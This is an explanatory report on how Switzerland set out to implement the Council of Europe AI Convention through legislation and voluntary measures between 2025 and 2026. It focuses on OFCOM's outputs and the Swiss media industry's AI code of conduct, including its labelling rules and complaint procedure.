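# Switzerland's promise of non-binding AI measures and what came of it, 2025–2026

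## What the Federal Council promised in February 2025

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). On 12 February 2025 its national government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention). It planned to implement part of the treaty through new legislation and another part through measures not required by law, such as companies' public declarations of the rules they follow for AI, or rules that an industry draws up and applies itself. The government gave its departments until the end of 2026 to do the preparatory work. By early December 2026 the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) had published two initial results, and the media industry had adopted its own code of conduct.

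How much of the promise this fulfils depends on what the government committed to, and its offices have not always worded that commitment the same way.

### The AI Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024, after 57 countries had negotiated it under a Swiss chair. The convention is the first binding intergovernmental agreement on AI, according to the *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the Swiss government's overview of its regulatory options, from OFCOM (BAKOM in German). States that join must protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life. They accept principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, and they must provide legal remedies, a framework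 for assessing risks and some form of supervision. The treaty bans no particular use of AI and only requires states to examine whether they need bans or moratoria.

The treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is much stricter with governments than with companies. Under Article 3, each state "shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's object and purpose, either by extending the treaty's principles to those firms or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice to the Council of Europe's Secretary General by the time it ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

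Article 1(2) leaves room for a non-binding route because it requires "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the treaty. The accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives examples of such measures, including "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation" and "non-legally binding measures". It states more directly that the duty to address risks from private firms "does not necessarily require additional legislation", and that states may use voluntary measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, as its opening lines state, but it does record what the drafters had in mind.

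A state must fulfil the duty but can choose how. Article 1(2) also requires the measures to reflect the severity and probability of the harm. A state that relied on voluntary codes would presumably still be in breach if companies ignored them.

The lighter treatment of companies drew criticism even before the treaty opened for signature. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Federal Council defended the wording in May 2025 in its answer to a parliamentary question, *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, which appears in translation on the Swiss legal website datenrecht.ch. It said the wording was meant to accommodate different legal systems, particularly outside Europe, so that more countries could ratify the treaty.

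Ratification alone changes nothing directly for Swiss companies. According to the law firm Bär & Karrer's commentary *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), the treaty is not self-executing, so it does not bind private parties directly or create private legal claims. Any effect on companies has to come through Swiss law or the voluntary measures.

### The overview of options

The Federal Council had ordered the overview on 22 November 2023 from the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), to which OFCOM belongs, and the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA). Some 25 federal offices worked on it through a coordination group. They compared regulation in 20 countries and surveyed the rules already planned in each sector of Swiss law, while the Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) checked Swiss law against the treaty.

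The FOJ found that Swiss law already seemed to satisfy some of the articles, for instance on the integrity of democratic processes, but did not go far enough on others, such as transparency and legal remedies. Switzerland had only scattered provisions on the framework for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems and on effective supervision of compliance with the treaty. The FOJ concluded that Switzerland would have to create new legal bases for both. On this analysis, non-binding measures such as industry codes could not fill those two gaps.

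BAKOM's overview then sets out three approaches, each going further than the one before:

1. Carry on as before. Each federal office adapts the rules in its own field when it sees a need, and Switzerland does not ratify the treaty. Business keeps a lot of freedom, but the officials expected gaps and contradictions on problems that all fields share, such as making AI decisions traceable.
2. Ratify the AI Convention, in a minimal or a more extensive version. In the minimal version the duties fall mainly on the state. It might have to enter its AI systems in a public register, while only a limited circle of private firms would have to carry out risk assessments, and supervisors could investigate but not punish. In the extensive version companies carry duties similar to the state's, and supervisors could gain the power to impose sanctions.
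3. Ratify the treaty and also introduce product rules modelled on the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places strict requirements on the high-risk ones. Swiss exporters would gain easier access to the EU market only if the EU also agreed to extend its agreement with Switzerland on the mutual recognition of product testing, which the officials thought possible in 2028 at the earliest.

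The Federal Council took the second approach but was less clear about which version. Asked about this in a parliamentary question, it replied in May 2025 that the rules would primarily affect state actors, and private ones "where necessary" if their AI could affect fundamental rights (datenrecht.ch's translation). That is close to the minimal version, though the government did not call it "minimal".

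The overview covers non-binding measures only briefly, at the end of a chapter on steps Switzerland could take under any of the three approaches. They follow a longer passage on regulatory sandboxes (trial projects partly exempt from existing law). The officials suggested that the state could support industry codes of conduct, or AI strategies by and for economic sectors. Their only example was the guide to AI in the journalists' code of the Swiss Press Council, the media's self-regulatory body for ethics.

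Swiss officials concluded twice in BAKOM's overview that self-regulation by the private sector would not be enough to meet the treaty's obligations, and they thought Switzerland was unlikely to reach the treaty's aims without state measures. Their view is stricter than that of the explanatory report, which accepts voluntary measures as a legitimate means. The two are compatible, because the explanatory report concerns what a state may try, while the officials were judging what would work in Switzerland. Still, the government had been advised not to rely on voluntary measures alone.

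The overview also contains some evidence on how soft rules perform. In 2020 the Federal Council adopted seven guidelines for the federal administration's own use of AI, and in 2024 OFCOM surveyed the administration about them. Respondents knew the guidelines and found them understandable, but the wording was so general that the guidelines had rather little effect on the design of actual projects. Just over a third of respondents saw a need for changes, mainly to make the guidelines more concrete. Guidelines for civil servants differ from an industry code, so the comparison is limited, but an industry code can be vague in the same way.

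### The decision and its parts

The overview had treated the voluntary measures as an optional extra, but the decision of 12 February made them part of how Switzerland means to fulfil the treaty. OFCOM's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, last modified that day, lists three key points. The first is that Switzerland will incorporate the treaty into its law. The second is that changes to legislation will be specific to single sectors as far as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The third is that the administration will develop legally non-binding measures "to implement the convention".

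The same page lists who will do the work, including two more departments: the Federal Department of Justice and Police (FDJP), to which the FOJ belongs, and the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research (EAER).

| Part of the decision | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification of the AI Convention | Federal Council, then Parliament | None given |
| Draft law for consultation | FDJP (FOJ), with DETEC and FDFA | End of 2026 |
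| Implementation plan for the non-binding measures | DETEC (OFCOM), with FDJP, FDFA and EAER | End of 2026 |
| The non-binding measures themselves | OFCOM coordinates; companies and associations would adopt them | None given |

The deadline in the third row, the end of 2026, is for producing a plan, not for getting companies to sign anything. The measures "may include self-declaration agreements or industry solutions", but neither is guaranteed. OFCOM describes the plan as covering the measures "not laid down in legislation", so its scope depends on what the FOJ puts into the draft law. The only firm instructions are that the plan must pay particular attention to compatibility with the approaches of Switzerland's main trading partners, and that people inside and outside the federal government must be involved in the work.

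OFCOM did not define the two examples either, and the English names for the first one vary. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* uses "voluntary commitment declarations". Swissinfo, the public broadcaster's international service, quoted the government as speaking of "self-disclosure agreements". *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Lenz & Staehelin, describes agreements under which the signatories certify themselves. These terms differ slightly in meaning. A company that discloses how it uses AI has promised less than one that commits to a rule, and self-certification needs a standard to certify against. All three involve a public statement by a company or an industry that it follows certain rules for AI. The second example, an industry solution, is a set of rules that the firms or associations of one industry write and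 apply themselves.

In its press release *AI regulation* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council also announced that work would continue on regulating AI in specific sectors such as healthcare and transport. The federal offices in charge of each field prepare these rules, which are binding on companies, unlike industry solutions. A new ordinance on self-driving cars would therefore not count towards the promise of non-binding measures, even though it would concern a single sector, as industry solutions do.

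### Signature and the road to ratification

Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, the head of DETEC, signed the AI Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH). By mid-May, the EU and 13 other states, including Canada and Japan, had also signed. Signing states an intention to join, but the treaty binds Switzerland only after ratification. The government must first formally consult cantons, parties and associations on a draft law, then send a final proposal to Parliament. If Parliament approves it, citizens can demand a popular vote by collecting enough signatures. The decision set no date for ratification, which could not reasonably have been expected by the end of 2026.

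### What had to be ready by the end of 2026

Sources differ on what was due to happen with the draft law by the end of 2026. According to OFCOM's page, the FDJP "is to prepare a consultation draft" by then. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's page first describes a bill "to be submitted for consultation" by that date, but further down has the FOJ only "preparing a draft bill". *Swiss AI Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Homburger, expected a draft to be "available for public consultation", while Swissinfo reported that Parliament would have the proposed changes by the deadline.

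Swissinfo's version does not fit the procedure, since Parliament considers a bill only after the consultation. Of the other two readings, OFCOM's is better supported because it dates from the day of the decision and comes from an office involved in the drafting. The Federal Council's answer of May 2025 also supports it. Asked why everyone should wait until the end of 2026, the Federal Council replied that it had estimated the time needed to prepare a preliminary draft for a law of this size, and that assessing the law's regulatory impact would take additional time.

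The difference matters because OFCOM has since scheduled the consultation for spring 2027 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the mandate was to submit the bill for consultation by the end of 2026, the government will miss the deadline. If the mandate was to prepare a draft, the FDJP can still meet it by finishing the text by 31 December, though outsiders may be unable to check this until the draft is published for consultation. Some people also understood the government to have said more than that it would prepare a draft. The parliamentary question of 2025 referred to a plan to "submit a consultation draft by the end of 2026".

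OFCOM was to draw up the implementation plan by the end of 2026, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery also wants it "completed" by then.

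## What the federal administration had delivered by December 2026

On 28 October 2026, two months before the deadline, the Federal Council took note of the state of the work and of OFCOM's first results, as Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported. This meant that the government acknowledged its officials' work and let it continue, but did not adopt it. The results were an inventory of what federal offices are doing about AI in their own fields and a guide for associations and companies that want to write an AI code of conduct. They did not include the implementation plan or the draft law.

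### Who does what

The FOJ still leads on the draft act and OFCOM on the non-binding measures. According to OFCOM, the act will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The last two are the gaps the FOJ had found in Swiss law, and the government is not leaving them to voluntary codes.

The FOJ also sought views from outside its drafting team at a working day on 27 October 2025 about implementing the convention. The day included breakout sessions by theme, and the FOJ sent participants 39 pages of preparatory material (Bundesamt für Justiz, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, 2025).

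A third office, the FDFA's Directorate of International Law, works with both the FOJ and OFCOM on bringing the treaty into Swiss law, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery.

OFCOM's examples of non-binding measures have changed since the decision. In February 2025 it named self-declaration agreements and industry solutions, both of which require a company or an industry to commit to something. In October 2026 it listed "sectoral dialogues, guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments". Officials can hold dialogues and publish guidelines without any company committing to anything. The government did not break its promise by widening the list, because the February measures were only examples, but the wider list makes it easier to say that measures exist.

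### The report on sector-specific measures

For its *Report on sector-specific measures for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, OFCOM surveyed all federal agencies about their current and planned measures. The sectors covered include transport, energy, health and media.

The official descriptions don't make it entirely clear what kind of activity the report counts. OFCOM introduces it as a report on "ongoing AI activities within the Federal Administration", then a few lines later as an overview of measures in various sectors. Inside IT described an inventory meant to show where authorities work with AI and where there are risks. The report could cover offices that use AI in their own work, offices that write AI rules for hospitals, or both, and only the rules have much to do with how Switzerland regulates companies.

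The government already had an inventory of this type. OFCOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, dated 16 December 2024, was one of the three studies behind the February 2025 decision. OFCOM sent an online questionnaire to 66 federal bodies, letting each decide what counted as AI, and 41 replied. The replies covered activity up to the summer of 2024. The offices ranged from those still working out whether they needed new rules to those already amending a law.

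That earlier study sorted planned or ongoing legal changes under ten headings:

- energy supply
- transport infrastructure
- financial markets, taxes and price monitoring
- public security, customs and border protection
- education and culture
- media and the formation of public opinion
- health
- public statistics
- rules specific to the administration
- intellectual property

All four sectors that OFCOM names for the 2026 report are on this list, so the new report probably adds mainly two more years of activity rather than new sectors. The update has some value, given how much AI changed between the summer of 2024 and the autumn of 2026. Its coverage may also be better, since 25 of 66 bodies did not answer the earlier survey and the new one is described as covering "all federal agencies". That phrase could, however, refer to the agencies OFCOM asked rather than those that replied.

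In 2019 the administration analysed the use of AI in 16 policy areas, under the EAER. Counting that analysis and the 2024 study, the 2026 report is at least the third stocktaking in seven years.

The new inventory may not all count towards the promise. OFCOM presents the report as a result of the non-binding strand, but the report only lists measures, and some of them may well be binding. The 2024 study dealt largely with changes to laws. OFCOM's summary of the 2026 report gives no total and does not separate binding measures from voluntary ones, or plans made since February 2025 from older ones. A new ordinance that an office had been preparing since 2023 would belong in such an overview, but it would not show whether the non-binding approach is working.

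The report could still be useful groundwork. OFCOM has to plan for what legislation leaves out, and it can hardly do that without knowing which offices are already legislating.

### What the federal offices had said about going sector by sector

In the 2024 study, BAKOM concluded that the Swiss sectors were well placed, because existing law mostly applies regardless of technology, and that only certain points needed action. Yet 80% of the officials who responded thought that a purely sectoral approach would not be enough and that a cross-sector one made sense. The problems they named overlapped heavily across sectors: opaque decisions, privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity. The officials were talking about regulation, but their warning also applies to the voluntary measures.

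They gave four reasons:

1. If each sector makes its own rules, nobody can ensure that all of them get adequate rules in good time.
2. Common requirements give more legal certainty and prevent the sectors' rules from drifting apart.
3. The rules have to be compatible with EU law.
4. A common approach makes better use of limited staff and expertise.

The Federal Council partly accommodated this view by choosing general rules for areas central to fundamental rights and sector-specific rules elsewhere. But industry codes bring back the same difficulties. Some industries may write a code early while others never write one. Two codes may define transparency differently, which is awkward for a company that belongs to both associations. A small association may have nobody who knows much about AI.

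Compatibility with EU law is also harder for some industries than for others. Product makers covered by Switzerland's agreement with the EU on mutual recognition of product testing must take account of the AI Act's product rules, and aviation must follow international standards. A voluntary code that ignored those rules would be of little use to exporters. Presumably this is partly why the government told OFCOM to pay attention to the approaches of Switzerland's main trading partners.

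### The guide on an AI code of conduct

OFCOM's second document, the *Guide on an AI Code of Conduct*, deals with some of these difficulties. It is a toolkit that associations and businesses can use to draw up voluntary guidelines for their use of AI. According to OFCOM, the guide offers text modules at three levels of detail and proposes a procedure for writing the guidelines.

The guide's intended readers match the two examples in the February 2025 decision. An association that used the guide to write rules for its members would be producing an industry solution, and a company that wrote and published its own code would be making something close to a self-declaration. The guide is therefore much closer than the other document to what the government promised.

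The guide's ready-made text should make codes cheaper to draft and more consistent. An association without AI specialists can start from OFCOM's wording, and codes built from the same modules are less likely to contradict one another. The guide can do little about uneven timing, because no association is required to use it.

Another known weakness of soft rules is that they can be too general to have much effect, as the administration's own AI guidelines were. The three levels of detail let an association avoid this by choosing more detailed modules. But it can also choose the least detailed version, and an association whose members disagree about AI has an obvious reason to do so. Every member could easily accept a hypothetical promise to use AI "responsibly", which an outsider would find nearly impossible to check. Members would find it harder to agree to label every AI-generated image,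 although anyone could then see whether a company kept that promise.

The guide arguably counts as a non-binding measure in its own right under OFCOM's list of October 2026, which includes guidelines, but it does not match the examples of February 2025, because OFCOM's publishing it does not mean that any company or industry has declared anything. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the measures. The treaty requires Switzerland to address the risks created by private firms' AI, and a guide does that only once firms act on it.

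It is too early to judge the guide by its uptake. OFCOM published it more than 20 months after the decision, so by early December 2026 associations had had about five weeks to work with it. The media industry had adopted its own code in May, before the guide came out.

### The implementation plan

The government's only firm request in the non-binding strand was for an implementation plan by the end of 2026. On 28 October, OFCOM still wrote that "the aim is to draw up an implementation plan". It gave no publication date or outline of the contents.

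In early December, OFCOM still has a little under four weeks to draw up the plan, so it is not yet late. OFCOM could also meet the deadline without the public noticing at first, since the mandate set no date for publishing the plan. The inventory records what federal offices are doing, and the guide helps those who choose to write a code. Both could contribute to the plan, but together they do not amount to one because neither commits anyone to introducing a specific measure in a specific industry by a set date.

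The Swiss Federal Chancellery has drawn up a different document with almost the same name, an implementation plan for the federal administration's AI strategy. The plan concerns how civil servants use AI. One of its eight measures is to strengthen coordination within the administration, partly by amending the ordinance on digitalisation and partly by moving the central contact point for AI to the Chancellery, which has run it since 1 February 2026.

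The government's stated priorities for 2026 add to the confusion. In the highlights of its annual objectives, the Federal Council devoted its paragraph on AI to this internal programme, announcing a decision on whether to set up a service to coordinate the administration's use of AI.

In September 2026 the administration cut its internal programme from eight measures to six because it had only two million francs for them, according to the Swiss IT Magazine news item *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The cuts do not concern the voluntary measures for companies and are not evidence that OFCOM's work has run short of money.

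### The consultation in spring 2027

The draft act will go to consultation in spring 2027, according to both OFCOM and Swiss IT Magazine on 28 October. OFCOM did not explain the timing. The Federal Council remarked in May 2025 that an impact assessment would take extra time, which may explain the date, but the government has not confirmed this.

The implementation plan is due before cantons, parties and associations have commented on the law, even though it is supposed to cover what the law leaves out. OFCOM is helping the FOJ draft the law, so it can work from that draft. If the consultation leads the government to add or drop a duty for companies, OFCOM will have to adjust the plan.

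Associations are in a weaker position because most of them will not see the draft bill until spring. An association that starts writing a code now can use OFCOM's text modules, but it cannot know which of the code's promises may later become legal obligations. Some will go ahead anyway, perhaps hoping that a working code will persuade the government to regulate their industry less. Others could reasonably wait a few months and read the bill first.

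## The Swiss media industry's AI code of conduct

On 7 May 2026, the media industry presented a code of conduct for the responsible use of AI at the Swiss Media Forum in Lucerne, without waiting for the draft law or OFCOM's guide. The code draws on the AI Convention and is the clearest Swiss example so far of what the government had called an industry solution.

### Who wrote the code

The publishers' association Schweizer Medien (VSM), the public broadcaster SRG SSR and the national news agency Keystone-SDA developed the code, according to Sperlich's *Swiss media industry adopts AI code*. Swissinfo's *Swiss media adopts AI code of conduct* lists as further supporters the publishers' associations of French-speaking and Italian-speaking Switzerland and the organisations of private radio and television. The Press Council welcomed the code.

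The code has broad backing from public and private media and from all three large language regions. But an association's support does not mean that all its members have signed, and the press reports give no number of signatories.

The government seems to have played only a small part in creating the code. No federal office appears among the drafters. Guy Parmelin, Switzerland's president in 2026, opened the forum with an appeal to use AI transparently and carefully, according to Bluewin's *Guy Parmelin calls for "smart use" of AI* (2026).

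The idea also predated the decision of February 2025. In November 2023 the Federal Media Commission (EMEK), which advises the government, listed industry self-regulation among the opportunities and a failure to agree on industry rules among the dangers in *Folgen des KI-Booms für die Medien*. By 2024 media associations, the Press Council and companies such as Ringier and SRG had all published guidelines or recommendations on AI, according to *KI im Journalismus*, a study from the University of Zurich. *Governance von KI im Journalismus*, a study on OFCOM's website, attributes the rush to generative AI, which brought into view the automated tools that newsrooms had used for years, mostly out of the audience's sight.

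The treaty probably gave the industry a framework for something it already had reasons to do. Unlike the earlier guidelines, the code sets a common standard and lets people complain to someone outside the company.

### What the companies promise

The reports describe seven duties:

- **Responsibility.** Media companies and their employees answer for the editorial content they publish, whether or not AI helped to make it. A publisher cannot blame a mistake on the software.
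- **Training.** Employees who use AI systems, or who work with the results, must receive training.
- **Copyright.** Companies undertake to respect it.
- **False information.** To protect democratic processes, companies must take steps against spreading false information.
- **Data protection.** Companies must follow data protection rules and take particular care of editorial content and confidential data when they use AI tools. A reporter should not, for example, paste a source's documents into a public chatbot.
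- **Public information.** Companies must tell the public how they use AI, for instance on a page of their website.
- **Labelling.** Companies must make certain AI content, and certain AI systems, recognisable as such.

The duties on copyright and data protection add little, because those laws apply to the media anyway. Responsibility for published content was not new either. *(Generative) KI in der Redaktion* (2025), a newsroom guide apparently from the publisher CH Media, already told editors in May 2025 that they were responsible at all times for what appeared in their papers. The duties to inform the public and to label content go further and are the easiest for outsiders to check.

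Keystone-SDA's information page *Tool, Not Replacement* states that an internal group is testing a "Police Robot", which drafts reports from media releases, and a tool that suggests opening lines. The page does not identify which individual reports began as machine drafts, so readers depend on labels for that information.

### What needs a label

In Sperlich's summary, the public must be able to recognise text, images and audio that are "completely AI-generated or published without review". Staff must appropriately check the accuracy of content they create or edit with AI and "possibly" label it. Chatbots and similar systems need a label if users could mistake them for humans.

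In Heise's translation of Sperlich's German article, the main rule applies "fundamentally". The German word was probably *grundsätzlich*, which in rules of this kind usually means "as a general principle" and allows exceptions.

SRG's own rules show what exceptions can look like in practice. SRG SSR (2026) adopted them on 21 April, about two weeks before the industry presented the code, and they took effect for all its employees on 1 June. They do not refer to the industry code, so they do not formally implement it, but they cover many of the same topics in more detail.

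| Type of content | Industry code, as Sperlich summarises it | SRG SSR's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Text made with AI and reviewed by a journalist | Check accuracy, possibly label | No label |
| AI translation that nobody reviewed | Must be recognisable | Label |
| Wholly AI-generated image | Must be recognisable | Label, except for clear satire in its original programme |
| Real photo improved with AI | Check accuracy, possibly label | No label if the factual meaning stays the same |
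| Synthetic voice | Must be recognisable | Label |
| Chatbot | Label if users could take it for a human | Always tell users |

The two sets of rules may differ on an article that AI wrote entirely and an editor then approved. Under the code as Sperlich summarises it, readers should be able to recognise such an article because it is completely AI-generated. SRG's rules require no label once the article has gone through normal editorial review. SRG argues that unnecessary labels can give a false impression. That may be true, but the exemption relies heavily on the editor reading carefully.

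SRG bans photorealistic AI images of real news events, even if they are labelled, and forbids cloning a real person's voice except in satire or in reports about AI. Swissinfo, which belongs to SRG, labels more than SRG requires. Its English report on the code carries a note that AI adapted it from French and that a journalist reviews such translations.

### How a complaint would proceed

Suppose a regional news site illustrates an article about a flood with a realistic picture of a village under water. The picture is entirely AI-generated and unlabelled. A reader who lives in the village notices that its church is missing.

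1. The reader writes to the company's AI reporting office, which anyone may contact about a violation. On these facts the company has broken the labelling rule. It can add a label, replace the picture or explain what went wrong, and if the reader is satisfied, the case ends there.
2. The company may disagree, perhaps by insisting that it only retouched a real photo. The reader can then turn to the independent ombudsperson for AI, who handles serious cases and those that the two sides could not settle amicably.
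3. The ombudsperson looks into the case and may mention it in the annual report that the code requires.

The procedure carries no fine at any stage, and the published descriptions of it mention no other sanction or power to order a correction. Readers can count on a second opinion from outside the company, but nothing more. The company probably risks only embarrassment, and only if the annual report names it.

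The industry has also created a certificate, which might add some pressure. The advertising media research institute WEMF offers a yearly "Responsible AI" audit, which checks whether a media company's internal rules, work processes, responsibilities and controls are good enough for responsible use of AI in journalism. A company that passes can use a quality label for one year and appears on a public list that advertisers can consult.

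The audit examines how a company works, not each picture it publishes, so a company could pass and still publish the flood picture by mistake. It would presumably not lose its certificate over a single complaint, but a series of complaints should interest the auditor at the next yearly review. Losing the certificate would be the closest thing to a penalty in the arrangement, and it could only affect companies that had applied for certification.

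Employers can also punish staff themselves. According to Sperlich, Germany's public broadcasters agreed on a joint AI code in January 2026, and a few weeks later the broadcaster ZDF aired an AI-generated film clip in a news report. The clip caused a nationwide debate, and ZDF dismissed the correspondent it held responsible. The case suggests that publicity can make self-regulation effective, at least at a large, widely watched broadcaster. A small news site might not attract the same attention.

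### Binding without a law

Sperlich describes the code as binding, although no law imposes it. Media companies commit themselves to its duties by signing, according to Bluewin's *Swiss media adopt a code of conduct on AI* (2026), so it binds only those that sign. A signatory that ignores the labelling rule breaks its promise to the public and the rest of the industry, but does not violate a statute.

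The English agency report on Bluewin calls the Swiss code the world's first legally binding instrument on AI, but Swissinfo's version of the same report uses that description for the AI Convention.

Existing law could still apply to some breaches. A publisher that advertised the quality label while ignoring the rules behind it might face a claim under Swiss unfair competition law, though for misleading its customers rather than for breaching the code.

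German media have legal duties on AI labelling as well as voluntary rules. On 3 December 2026 the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF and the private media association VAUNET presented joint labelling guidelines, as announced in ZDF's *Öffentlich-rechtliche und private Medien stellen gemeinsame Leitlinien für KI-Kennzeichnung vor* (2026). The guidelines sort AI content by risk into three levels: no label, a general notice, or a label directly on the content. They also explain how media companies can meet the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. A German broadcaster that disregarded the guidelines would still have to comply with the Act, but a Swiss newspaper that left the Swiss code would have no general duty to label AI content for its Swiss readers.

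Switzerland may yet add such a duty, because the transparency rules in the planned law could cover private companies. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, Thouvenin (2026) examined what Swiss law still needs in this area and what the options are. If Parliament required labels, the code would serve, like the German guidelines, as guidance for newsrooms on how to comply.

*Governance von KI im Journalismus Zusammenfassung*, a summary of the study on OFCOM's website, advises against a comprehensive AI law and argues that rules for AI in journalism have to allow for changes in the technology. This is a reason to keep most of the rules out of legislation, since an industry can rewrite a code much faster than Parliament can amend an act. SRG, for example, has committed itself to reviewing its AI rules at least every six months. But this reasoning applies mainly to detailed rules. A short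 legal duty to label misleading AI images would not become outdated quickly, and the industry could still work out the exceptions itself.

### What was in place by early December

The industry gave itself until the end of 2026 to implement the code, so in early December it still has a few weeks left. The associations have already adopted the text. WEMF offers its audit and scheduled a free introductory webinar on it for 26 May (WEMF, 2026). SRG's internal rules have applied since June.

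By early December, the industry appears to have announced neither the appointment of the independent ombudsperson nor the code's entry into force. It may be planning to announce both at the end of the year. Until someone holds the post, a reader who disagrees with a company's answer has nowhere to appeal under the code, and there is no one to write the annual report. The first report can hardly appear before 2027 in any case.

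### What the Press Council's experience suggests

The Press Council (Schweizer Presserat) is the nearest precedent, since it also handles complaints but cannot fine anyone. It received 178 complaints in 2025, up from 130 in 2024 and 85 in 2022, and close to its record of 181, set in 2020 during the pandemic (Schweizer Presserat, 2026). In 2025 it upheld 20 complaints wholly or in part and dismissed 25.

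These numbers support the case for self-regulation in one respect, because people use the council and it does find against the media. But its workload has more than doubled in three years, and it has made complaining harder, presumably to protect its limited resources. New fees apply from a person's first complaint in 2026, and the deadline for submitting one is shorter. A reader with a minor grievance is now more likely to let it go.

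The AI ombudsperson should see fewer cases because companies deal with complaints first. This saves money, but the company under suspicion answers first, and some readers will not take their complaint further. It is not yet public whether the ombudsperson will charge fees. If the post attracts many complaints and has a small budget, it could make the same choice as the Press Council.

Complaint numbers are also a poor measure of how well the media behave. Of the 178 complaints in 2025, 148 concerned media in German-speaking Switzerland and only 25 concerned media in the French-speaking part, where roughly a quarter of the population lives. This is probably because fewer people there think of complaining to the Press Council, rather than because French-language journalists are that much more ethical.

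With AI, detection is a bigger problem than awareness, because readers can complain only about AI use that they notice. EMEK already expected in 2023 that audiences would no longer be able to tell whether a person or a machine had made a piece. The villager in the invented case knew the church, but most readers of the article would not. The more convincing an unlabelled picture is, the less likely anyone is to report it, so a system that relies on complaints will tend to miss the pictures that mislead people most. WEMF's audit could help, because an auditor can ask how a newsroom keeps track of its AI images, but the audit is voluntary.

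The code also does not bind outlets that stay outside it. *Willkommen in der neuen Medienwelt* (Steinmann, September 2026) described We News, an entirely AI-run Swiss news site that had been online for about two months. The site listed 13 editors and 31 regional correspondents, all invented, and took its articles from other sources. An illustration for an article about Zurich's drinking water showed a waterworks and a church that do not exist.

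When Steinmann asked OFCOM about the site, the office pointed to other bodies: the intellectual property institute for the copied texts, the economic affairs secretariat for possible unfair competition, and the Press Council for journalistic ethics. At least the first two deal with laws that apply to everyone. A site that invents its staff has little reason to sign a code that would require it to disclose this. Established media can use the code to distinguish themselves from such sites, which may be its main commercial attraction, but it helps readers of We News only if they know to look for the label.

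### The energy industry and others

The energy industry has also presented ideas on self-regulation, at an advisory board meeting that dealt with the media too, but nothing beyond these ideas is publicly known so far. No other industry appears to have adopted a comparable code tied to the AI Convention by early December 2026.

The media had a head start because their companies and associations had already written AI guidelines and had decades of experience with the Press Council. They also sell a product that depends on being believed. When presenting the code, VSM's president, Andrea Masüger, called trust the media's most valuable asset. An electricity supplier has less to gain from a label for customers, who rarely see its AI at work, and the risks of AI in a power grid are arguably better addressed by technical standards and safety law than by a public promise. Other industries might still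 copy the complaints procedure, but they would have to write most of the duties themselves.

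## How the non-binding approach was judged

Most people who judged the non-binding approach did so before the media industry adopted its code in May 2026 and OFCOM published its guide that October. They were assessing the idea of voluntary measures, or the government's plan for them, and had few results to evaluate.

### Business and an early critic

economiesuisse, the umbrella association of Swiss business, responded on the day of the decision. In economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), Angela Anthamatten and Lukas Federer welcomed the plan to use industry agreements and self-declarations alongside legislation, and called it far-sighted. They argued that many Swiss laws already cover AI, so the government should only fix specific gaps. Strict or detailed rules could slow innovation and put Swiss companies at a disadvantage against competitors from less regulated countries.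 They rejected a Swiss copy of the EU's AI Act for this reason, though they wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with it so that no new trade barriers arise.

These are mainly arguments against a strict law. Someone could accept them all and still doubt that companies will write codes or follow them. economiesuisse offered no evidence on how self-declarations had worked elsewhere and did not commit to writing one itself.

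digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes the country's digitalisation, was also pleased. Its spokesperson, Ottavia Masserini, told Swissinfo that the "emphasis on self-regulation and minimal bureaucracy" would let companies develop AI without unnecessary constraints.

Before the decision, AlgorithmWatch (2024), a non-profit organisation with offices in Zurich and Berlin, argued that Switzerland also needed legal measures, both to prevent harm and to encourage responsible supply chains, sustainable development and a fair market for AI. When the government announced its strategy, the organisation called it a step in the right direction but "timid and not very far-sighted" in comments to Swissinfo.

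Economiesuisse and AlgorithmWatch disagreed on whether the plan was far-sighted, and neither could cite any results. They were closer on combining legislation with other measures. Economiesuisse accepted that some laws needed changing, and AlgorithmWatch asked for legislation in addition to other measures, but they differed on how much the law should cover. AlgorithmWatch's remark was about the whole strategy, not voluntary codes in particular.

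### The federal auditors

The Federal Audit Office, which is independent of OFCOM, examined the approach in 2025 as part of an audit of how well the federal administration was prepared to adopt AI. Audit offices in ten countries took part in the wider project. In the Swiss report, *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, 2025), the auditors concluded that the combination of binding and non-binding rules was fit for purpose because it balanced sufficient freedom with necessary regulation. They also found that the next steps were clearly defined and that some had already begun.

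The auditors' endorsement is the most independent the approach has received, but it covers very little. They did their fieldwork between 3 February and 28 March 2025 and disregarded later events. They interviewed only public bodies, so they had no direct evidence on whether companies would make voluntary commitments.

They approved of soft rules in principle. But they looked at one existing set, the administration's own AI guidelines, and shared the view that these are too general.

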